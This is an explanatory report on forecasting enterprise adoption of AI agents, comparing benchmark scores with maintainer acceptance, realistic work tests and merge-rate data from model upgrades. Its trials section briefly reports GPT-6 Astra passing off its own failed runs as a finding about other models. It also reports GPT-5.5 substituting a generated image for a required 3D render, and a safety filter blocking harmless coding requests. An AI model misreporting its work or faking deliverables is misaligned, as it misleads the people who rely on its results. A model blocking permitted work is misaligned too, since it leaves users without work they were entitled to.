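# Forecasting how fast companies will adopt AI agents: deployment evidence and benchmark scores

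## What agent adoption means and how to state a forecast of it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, to carry out tasks with several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Forecasts of agent adoption estimate how many companies will use agents, for how much of their work, and how closely people will check the results. Forecasters can use agents' scores on standard tests and records of what happens when companies use them. Test scores have risen fast, and *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of large organisations extending agents beyond a first use rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year.

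### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a supplier's invoice reaches a company by email. The agent opens the attachment, reads the amounts, finds the matching purchase order in the accounting system, compares it with the delivery record, enters the invoice in the ledger and schedules the payment. If the supplier has billed for forty boxes and the warehouse received thirty-six, the agent drafts a query. The agent carries out these steps itself, whereas a chatbot could explain them to a clerk.

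Researchers define AI agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions. McKinsey's survey counts only systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow by themselves. The definition affects how many companies count as adopters. According to ITPro's *Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it*, the research firm Forrester found that most enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents but that only a small minority used them in operations beyond "agentish" chatbots.

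A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or agents. A benchmark for invoices might hold 500 documents with known correct ledger entries, and the score would be the share that the agent enters correctly. A pilot is a limited trial that a company runs before deciding on regular use, such as three months in one office with a clerk checking everything. Production is regular use on real work, with real suppliers and money. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and distinguished pilots from production in much the same way. However, their main results combine pilots and production systems as "deployed agents", so they are not evidence about production alone.

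Surveys also use the category of scaling, which means extending a system beyond its first use in a company. McKinsey (2025) counted an organisation as scaling if it was expanding its use of agents within at least one business function. This is a fairly low bar, since a company that takes its invoice agent from one office to four would qualify even if no other department had ever used an agent.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent runs without its user's involvement, and defines five levels by the user's role. The same model with the same tools could serve all five. In invoice processing, for example, a user acting as an operator does the invoices herself and asks the agent to read a figure. A collaborator shares the batch with the agent and can take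 over any item. A consultant lets the agent run the batch and gives advice along the way. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs a signature on a consequential payment. An observer can only read the log and switch the agent off.

The same label can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares definitions and scales, including one scale on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and another on which the user is the "consultant" at level 3. The first scale also uses the word "agent" only for its fully autonomous top level, although most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A forecast that agents will "reach level 3" is ambiguous unless the forecaster names the scale.

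### From a capable model to a trusting company

After a model can process an invoice, several steps remain before a company lets it do so alone, and adoption can stall at any of them.

1. The agent can do the task. Given a clean invoice and the right purchase order, it produces the correct entry.
2. It does so reliably on the company's own cases. Pan and colleagues take reliability to be the probability of running without failure for a set period in a set environment, and a real accounts office is an environment of smudged scans and mistyped orders. An agent that handles 98 percent of invoices correctly, at 100 invoices a day, will get through only about 13 percent of days without a mistake (0.98 to the power of 100, if errors are independent).
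3. Checking it costs less than it saves. If a clerk needs six minutes to enter an invoice and two to check the agent's entry, the company gains up to four. If checking means finding the order and the delivery note all over again, the gain may vanish. Anthropic suggests that costly verification could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine and finance, whereas people can run and test software.
4. The pilot becomes regular use. Somebody has to pay for the agent, connect it to an old ledger system and satisfy the auditors. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had narrowed their deployments to fit older systems and existing compliance rules.
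5. The company relaxes review. It changes its oversight policy, the rule that decides which of an agent's actions or results a person checks, from every invoice to (for instance) those above €5,000 plus a random sample.
6. Use spreads to other work, such as expense claims or supplier contracts. A good record on invoices is weak evidence about contracts, so the company must repeat much of the earlier testing for each new kind of task.

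A company that has come this far has a broad-scope autonomous agent, which it trusts to do many kinds of task, most of them without a person approving each action or result. The order is not rigid. A company may use a closely checked agent in five departments before it relaxes review in any of them, and it can go back to checking everything after one expensive error.

A benchmark measures the first step. It may also tell a forecaster something about the second if its tasks resemble the company's own cases, but it leaves out the clerk's wages, the auditor and the twenty-year-old ledger software. Anthropic notes that tests by METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task models can complete, measure capability in an idealised setting without human interaction or real consequences. From its own usage data, Anthropic concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models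 can handle. Feng and colleagues propose a test that would narrow the gap somewhat. The tester first runs the agent with no help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent passes a set success rate. The result is the least help the agent needs. This test would still not measure the last three steps.

Suppose 1,000 companies want an invoice agent, and assume the following invented rates. A capable agent exists for 950 of them. It is reliable enough on the company's own cases at 70 percent of those, and at 70 percent of the companies where it is reliable, it is useful enough to justify checking its work. Half of the companies left move from pilot to regular use, 30 percent of those relax review, and 30 percent of that group extend the agent to other work. About 21 companies reach this last stage. If a new model raised the first number from 950 to 1,000 and changed nothing else,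 the total would be 22. Doubling the share that relax review would instead raise the total to 42. A better model will often improve the later rates too, particularly reliability, and the value of benchmark scores to a forecaster depends largely on how much it improves them.

### Four quantities under one name

People use "adoption" for at least four quantities. The loosest is the share of firms with any agent at all, even a single pilot. The other three are the share of firms that are scaling agents, the share of work that agents do, and the share of that work that no person reviews. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly separates how broadly and extensively people will use AI from how much autonomy they will grant it.

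A count of the firms that have adopted AI misses growth in use inside those firms. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, attribute the growth of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, both to new firms and to heavier use at firms that already had it. Only the new firms raise the count of adopters. With agents, the number of users can greatly understate the amount of use. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and found that the few personal-account holders who used it accounted for a far larger share of output than of users. They argue that agents change what adoption means, because what people delegate and how much of it the system executes now matter as much as who has logged in.

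Other measures fall between the four. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model grade large companies' annual filings from 1 (no evidence of current adoption) to 5 (AI embedded across the business and central to its strategy). The scale measures how deeply a company uses AI, which a yes-or-no count does not. But it covers all kinds of AI, not just agents, and a company could score 5 even if its staff checked every output.

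Calder Supply, an invented distributor of machine parts, shows how far the four can diverge. Calder receives 10,000 invoices a month, and handling them takes up 2 percent of its office hours. Its agent, which started in one warehouse and is now spreading to the others, prepares 6,000 of these invoices. That is 1.2 percent of office work if all invoices take equal time. In March, a clerk approves every invoice the agent prepares before it is paid. By September, Calder lets the agent pay small invoices without approval if they match their orders exactly, which covers 1,500 a month.

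| Measure of adoption | Calder in March | Calder in September |
|---|---|---|
| Has any agent | Yes | Yes |
| Is scaling agents | Yes | Yes |
| Share of office work that agents do | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Share of agents' work that no person reviews | 0% | 25% |

In March, Calder counts as an adopter on the first two measures, barely on the third, and not on the fourth. The September change matters most for trust, but it doesn't affect the first three rows. An agent does 0.3 percent of all office work unreviewed, which is the product of the last two rows. The unreviewed share also depends on whether it is measured in invoices or money. If the 1,500 small invoices average €200 and the other 4,500 average €4,000, the agent pays a quarter of its invoices without review, but those make up less than 2 percent of the money.

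"Review" here means that a person looks at the particular action or result before it takes effect, so a spot check the following week does not count. This definition cannot exclude a clerk who clicks "approve" three hundred times an hour. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of approval-based designs.

### Turning "agents will be trusted soon" into a question

No event could prove that sentence wrong. The forecasting website Metaculus suggests testing a question by asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example that does poorly on this test, and recommend replacing it with several narrower questions, such as ones about the country's GDP ranking or the dollar's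 status as a reserve currency.

Forecasts of adoption are prone to the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the end date approached, "regularly" and "restaurant" were too vague to settle the bet, so it went to an arbiter. The bet specified a date and a price but no source for the answer.

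To be resolvable, a question about agents needs a population (which companies), a threshold (how much of what), a calendar date and a named source. The threshold should also exclude what *Best practices for question writing* calls trivial pathways. For example, if the question were whether any large company will run an agent without review, one unattended program that sends meeting reminders would make the answer yes. Metaculus also advises against outcomes that depend on somebody's choice of words, so the question shouldn't be whether a chief executive will announce that the company "trusts" its agents.

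Sources change how they measure adoption, so the question needs a fallback. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI in producing goods and services and began asking about use in any business function. According to figures cited by Yu and colleagues, the reported share roughly doubled within about half a year, growing far faster than the old series had over the previous year. The result of any forecast on that number would have depended mostly on the change of wording. McKinsey has also redefined "AI use" several times since 2017. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a recurring survey of experts, includes a fallback in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The answer will come from a future round of a named St. Louis Fed study or from a similar study that a panel of experts selects.

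The question on scaling can rest on a survey that already exists:

> Will McKinsey report in 2027 that at least 50 percent of State of AI survey respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more say they are scaling AI agents in at least one business function? The question resolves on the first report of the survey that year to include this figure.

The question uses McKinsey's figure for AI agents as a whole, not its separate figure for software coding agents, and the base includes respondents whose organisations use no AI. If McKinsey publishes no such figure by December 31, 2027, or changes its definition of agents or its revenue cut-off, three judges appointed at the outset choose the nearest comparable survey. If they find none, the question is void. Metaculus asks question writers to decide whether they are forecasting what a source will report or the truth behind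 it. This question is about what the survey will report, so forecasters have to account for any exaggeration by respondents.

Unreviewed work is harder, because no regular publication measures it across companies:

> On December 31, 2028, will at least 10 percent of companies with annual revenue of $1 billion or more have agents in production in three or more business functions where the agents complete most of their tasks without a person reviewing the action or result before it takes effect?

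The second question is about actual adoption. Three judges settle it using the first study published by December 31, 2029 that covers at least 200 such companies and defines review in this way, and they void it if no study qualifies. The requirement of three functions excludes both the reminder program and Calder. Anthropic's usage data are the closest available source, but they cover only one provider and can err in both directions. The automated classifier sometimes finds human involvement where there was none, and it cannot detect a review that takes place later in the customer's own systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, urges AI companies to publish more data on deployment and frequency of use. Unless those companies or someone else also measures review, the second question has a real chance of being voided, so a forecaster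 who takes it on should pair it with narrower questions about provider logs that will settle sooner.

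## How far benchmark scores overstate accepted work

A benchmark score is useful for forecasting adoption only if it helps predict what people will accept as finished work. Software is a good place to check this because most AI model developers publish coding scores and open-source projects keep public records of the changes they accepted.

### How automated tests grade a code change

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) on the code-hosting site GitHub. A person later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that the project merges if it accepts it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change.

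According to one issue filed for the web framework Django, the check on new usernames accepted names that ended in a line break. A test for the fix could submit such a name and check that Django rejects it. This test would fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Other tests, which pass both before and after the fix, check that other features still work. The agent sees none of these tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent's change counts as a success only if every test passes.

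These tests check only how the program behaves in the cases they cover, so a change can pass them all and still ignore the project's coding conventions or break something untested. Maintainers, the people who run an open-source project and decide which changes go in, care about both problems because they will have to keep working with the code.

The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Most often, the tests rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests require a function with a particular name that the issue never mentions, so a working fix that names the function differently fails. The audit covered only tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark's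 500, and some of the 362 unaudited tasks may be flawed too. The research group Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent, and now labels the benchmark "flawed".

Scores fall when tests are too strict and rise when models have seen the tasks during training. OpenAI found that for some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, instead.

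OpenAI later retracted that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best score on the 731 public tasks still rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that fails fewer than 20 percent of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. The score alone does not show how many of those passes were good fixes.

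### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR reported a study in which four project maintainers judged AI models' changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. They either accepted a change or requested revisions and gave a main reason.

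In its main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the automated tests as a rejection. Some of those changes could have been good, but when maintainers reviewed a small set of failed changes covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human-written changes, although the projects had merged all of them. Part of any rejection rate therefore comes from the reviewer's taste or the conditions of the study. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If maintainers accept 34 of a model's 100 changes, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50 percent. Every human-written change passes the automated tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

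On average, test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than unadjusted ones. The averages themselves can be calculated from these two gaps. If *a* is the average test score and *m* the average unadjusted acceptance rate, then *a* − *m* = 34.9 and *a* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *m*(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so *m* is about 23 percent, *a* is about 58 percent, and the adjusted acceptance rate, *m*/0.68, is about 33 percent. By the adjusted measure, a little under 60 percent of the apparent successes were accepted on review.

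The human acceptance rate used as the baseline is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 changes, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 55 to 81 percent. Across that interval, the adjusted score of 50 percent in the example could range from 42 to 62 percent. METR's own intervals do not include this uncertainty.

A forecaster also needs to know whether the gap is growing. If it stays the same, acceptance still rises with benchmark scores, but at a lower level. METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The table gives standard errors in brackets, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of an estimate.

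| Changes included | Test score minus acceptance (points) | Yearly rise in test score minus yearly rise in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
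| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in the middle column is large in every row. In the last column, the interval for all five models runs from about −1 to 20, which includes zero. The trend is a line through five points, and leaving out one model (GPT-5) cuts the estimate by more than half. In scikit-learn, acceptance even appears to have risen faster than test scores. METR treats the slower rise in acceptance as only weak evidence, and a forecaster should not use it to predict a widening gap.

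METR's data provide some evidence that the gap isn't only due to maintainers rejecting code over style that a company would happily use. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and when METR counted anything above 80 percent of the way as a success, scores were still roughly half of those from the tests. Poor code quality was a common reason for rejection, but the maintainers also turned down changes that broke other code or did not solve the problem in the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was notably weak.

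The choice of grader also affects METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success was judged by automated tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

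METR does not conclude that agents cannot pass review. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. Better prompting might fix many of the style faults. The reviewers also worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. If this made them more lenient towards those changes, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favours the models. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025. The 24 points therefore measure older models' first drafts on one benchmark, and current agents may do better or worse.

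### Tests closer to paid work

Some newer tests are designed to measure whether work would be accepted. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives agents real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

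The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a later high of 4.17 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, followed by 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent by November 2026. On the index's 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 acceptable results to about 99 in thirteen months.

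Some of the rise may come from a better set-up rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety improved the set-up for the round that included Fable 5. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. A company could use the same set-up, so the higher score is relevant to adoption, but it would be a poor guide to how well an agent does in one quick attempt.

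The projects also show why grading is hard. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a realistic picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and untextured. A grader would have to open the 3D model to notice. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, it tuned the judge to match human grades on four older models, whose combined success rate was 3.3 percent. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, compared with 6.25 percent from human graders, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8 percent, compared with 8.33 percent. It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A correction that fits one generation of models may not fit the next, and this applies to METR's 24 points as well.

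FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a software change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. METR asked its four reviewers much the same question. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. The tasks and models differ from those behind the 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the effect of stricter grading.

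Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers Epoch's next round, in November, which included newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but again no model met the employee standard on any task.

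An agent can average 82 percent and finish no tasks, because finishing a task usually means meeting all of its requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently. At 65 percent per requirement it completes about 1 task in 75, at 82 percent about 1 in 7, and at 95 percent about 6 in 10. Real requirements are not independent, and the hardest ones tend to come last, but the example shows how acceptable work can stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common. Epoch has already seen this happen with one task. It removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing solved tasks also keeps the average down, so the trial's scores may understate progress.

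Realistic tests have therefore started with lower scores than test-graded benchmarks, but a low score on a realistic test is weak evidence that progress will be slow. Anyone who predicted from the 2.5 percent score of October 2025 that scores on the index would stay low for years would have been badly wrong within thirteen months. The index does not measure whether clients have handed freelance work over to agents.

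### Whether a ranking carries over to new tasks

A benchmark score that is too high could still identify the better agent. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome it is meant to stand for. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), from an IBM-led group, defines it more narrowly as the correlation between agents' ranks on tasks in the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. Researchers can calculate this correlation without tracking how agents perform in companies.

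The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. For example, if five agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the public tasks and 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3 on the hidden ones, the differences are 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2. Their squares add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/120, or −0.1, and the public ranking would not have helped in choosing an agent for the hidden tasks.

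Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose three tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest sets aside part of the same benchmark. The second ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and checks the ranking on another kind, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords requests without changing their meaning, renames machines or adds irrelevant detail. A company's own requests are likely to differ from those in a benchmark in all these ways.

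Their main evidence is a contest for agents that help to maintain industrial equipment. In the execution part of the contest, the correlation between public and hidden ranks was −0.13. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), the original account, gives the same figure. The calculation included only 13 entries, though it is often described as a result from 149 teams, which is the number that registered. Each entry faced 11 public and 11 hidden tasks, and the public scores took just five different values, so many entries tied. The leader got 8 public tasks and 5 hidden tasks right.

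Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that the public scores gave no indication of hidden performance, but 13 entries are too few to support that conclusion. The later paper gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.64 to +0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only". That interval makes a very strong correlation unlikely but is consistent with a moderate one. In the planning part of the contest, which had 20 entries, the correlation was 0.69, so the ranking was fairly similar on public and hidden tasks, even though the average score fell from 54.0 percent on the public tasks to 42.7 percent on the hidden ones.

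A more important limit for forecasting is that every entry used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, and teams competed on the instructions and software around it. The contest therefore shows how rankings of set-ups carry over, but forecasters usually want to know about rankings of models. Epoch's trial provides some evidence on models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, but the two tied on Epoch's own work. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. Two pairs of models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they suggest that small differences at the top of an index are a poor basis for choosing between agents.

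Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues say they have not run the large experiment their proposal needs. All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, and they have no data linking rankings to results in deployed systems, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises. Their measure would show whether a benchmark predicts performance on other test tasks, but they would need further evidence to show that the benchmark predicts what companies do.

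### Discounting a score

Suppose Calder Supply, the fictional parts distributor, wants an agent to make small changes to its ordering software, and a vendor advertises one that scored 80 percent on a public coding benchmark. Calder can turn that score into a rough estimate of useful work by asking who graded the results, whether the tasks were public, whether the agent could retry, and what a failure would cost.

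If automated tests did the grading, METR's results are the best available guide to the discount, but there is more than one way to calculate it. Subtracting 24 points from 80 gives 56 percent, while multiplying 80 by the ratio of adjusted acceptance to test scores (33/58) gives 46 percent. We can't tell from METR's study which is right for scores this high, so Calder should keep both. Both assume that Calder's reviewer would accept any change as good as the human-written ones in the study. If human judges had compared the work with a professional's, this discount would be unnecessary. If another AI model had graded it, Calder could put some trust in the ranking of agents but little in the percentages.

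Public tasks call for a further discount, because a model may have seen the answers or its developers may have tuned the agent to the benchmark. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found that many agent benchmarks had too few hidden tasks to guard against this, or none at all. No general figure exists for the effect. In the planning part of the maintenance contest, scores on hidden tasks averaged 79 percent of scores on public ones, although the hidden tasks may also have been harder. Multiplying Calder's two estimates by 0.79 gives about 37 and 44 percent. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code from real companies, and the best, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8 percent. That test had only ten tasks, too few to confirm either estimate, but it suggests that the advertised 80 percent is optimistic.

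Retries can raise or lower the estimate. If the vendor counted a task as solved when any of three independent attempts succeeded, an 80 percent score would mean only a 42 percent chance per attempt (1 − 0.2^(1/3)), before any other discount. But Calder may also allow revisions. If 40 percent of changes pass at first and the agent repairs half of the rest after comments, 70 percent pass in the end, though the 60 percent that failed at first need a second review.

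Whether a success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose each accepted change saves an hour of programming and each review takes 15 minutes. If Calder reviews 100 changes once each and accepts 40, it saves 40 hours and spends 25 on reviewing, for a net gain of 15 hours. At the advertised 80 percent success rate, it would expect to gain 55 hours. But if one faulty change gets past the reviewer, stops orders from going out and takes 20 hours to repair, Calder has a net loss of 5 hours.

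## Whether a higher-scoring model gets more work done

Suppose Calder's vendor now offers a newer model that scores ten points higher. A forecaster needs to know whether gains of that size change how much work people finish. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied this using an unplanned interruption in access to Claude Fable 5. The US government placed export controls on the model on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company withdrew the model from everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It restored access 19 days later, on July 1.

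### Why a forced switch helps

Developers normally choose their own model, so a simple comparison of models also reflects who uses each one and for what. Early users of a new model may be more skilled, or may save it for their hardest tasks. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7 percent of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8, an older and weaker Claude model, but only 89.2 percent of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

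The suspension of Fable 5 stopped developers from choosing it, while the developers and their projects stayed the same. Hua followed 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in a pull request during its first three days. In those days, 82.3 percent of their tracked pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9 percent did, and 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2 percent.

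A simple before-and-after comparison would still mix the loss of the model with anything else that changed in June. Hua therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The unaffected group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 that summer but never Fable 5. Suppose Fable 5 users merged 94 percent of their changes with the model and 91 percent without it, while the other group went from 93 to 91.5 percent over the same days. The first group fell by 3 points and the second by 1.5, so the method would credit Fable 5 with the remaining 1.5. (These rates are invented.)

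Hua's model does this for each pull request:

merged within 7 days = developer effect + day effect + β₀(before release) + β₁(first access) + β₃(access restored) + error

The developer effect accounts for lasting differences between developers, and the day effect accounts for anything that affected everyone on a given date. Each bracket equals 1 for a Fable 5 user's pull request in that phase and 0 otherwise. The suspension phase has no bracket because it is the baseline. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃. This estimate is valid only if the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel without the suspension.

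### What the suspension and the upgrades showed

The merge rate was 1.4 points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so Hua's data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a gain of about four points.

The estimate depends somewhat on the baseline. Nobody had Fable 5 before its release or during the suspension, so β₀ should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is also compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the effect Hua was looking for. With the weeks before the release as the baseline, the same coefficients would have put Fable 5's advantage at about 4 points.

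Having access to Fable 5 also did not mean using it for every task. The model was first available for three days, and after it returned, 26.9 percent of the group's tracked changes named it. This figure may undercount its use, because another third of the changes credited Claude without naming a model. Until July 7, many subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits. Anthropic had also added a stricter safety filter, which blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8.

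Hua adjusts for partial use by dividing the effect of access by the difference in use. The share of changes naming Fable 5 was on average 54 points higher when it was available, so the estimated effect for each change that used it is +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0). The same developers merged about 92 percent of all their pull requests during the suspension, so their merge rate could rise by at most about 8 points. The top of the interval is also 8 points, so the suspension data alone can't rule out that Fable 5 gets nearly every change merged.

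A second analysis, of ordinary model upgrades, is more precise. Hua compared the pull requests developers made using the old model in the week before a release to those the same developers made using the new model in the week after. The main estimate covers 1,208 developers and five upgrades.

| Upgrade in 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro score (%) | Change in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
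| Opus 4.6 to 4.7, April | 53.4 to 64.3 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8, May | 64.3 to 69.2 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5, July | 69.2 to 79.2 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5, September | 79.2 to 89.9 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5, September | 63.2 to 81.3 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five, weighted by precision | | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

The table shows no sign that larger benchmark gains led to larger gains in merge rate. Sonnet 5.5 had the largest rise in score and the second-worst change in merge rate. The five negative estimates do not show that newer models are worse, because merge rates also fell by 0.7 points among developers who kept their old model, and a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overlapped with the April release.

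Developers who switched also merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval of −4.9 to +10.2 percent. A developer who always used the newest Opus model went through five upgrades between February and September. If each upgrade raised weekly output by 2.4 percent, the total increase would be about 13 percent. If each raised it by 10.2 percent, the total would be about 63 percent. Hua's weekly counts are consistent with either total.

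### What a merge rate near its maximum can hide

Before the upgrades, developers who were about to switch already merged 94.5 percent of their changes within a week, and 83.8 percent of these developers merged all of theirs. A perfect new model could have raised the merge rate by only 5.5 points. A model that got a fifth of the remaining changes merged would raise it by 1.1 points, which is hard to detect in a few weeks of data.

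Limited room for improvement does not fully explain the result. The main upgrade estimate rules out a gain above 0.2 points, or about 4 percent of the available room. The comparison with developers who did not switch rules out a gain above 0.9 points, or about a sixth of that room. Hua also examined outcomes with more room to rise. The share of changes merged within an hour stayed at about three-quarters. Among developers with at least one unmerged change beforehand, those who switched did no better than those who did not, although the interval (−6.9 to +4.3 points) is too wide to rule out a useful gain.

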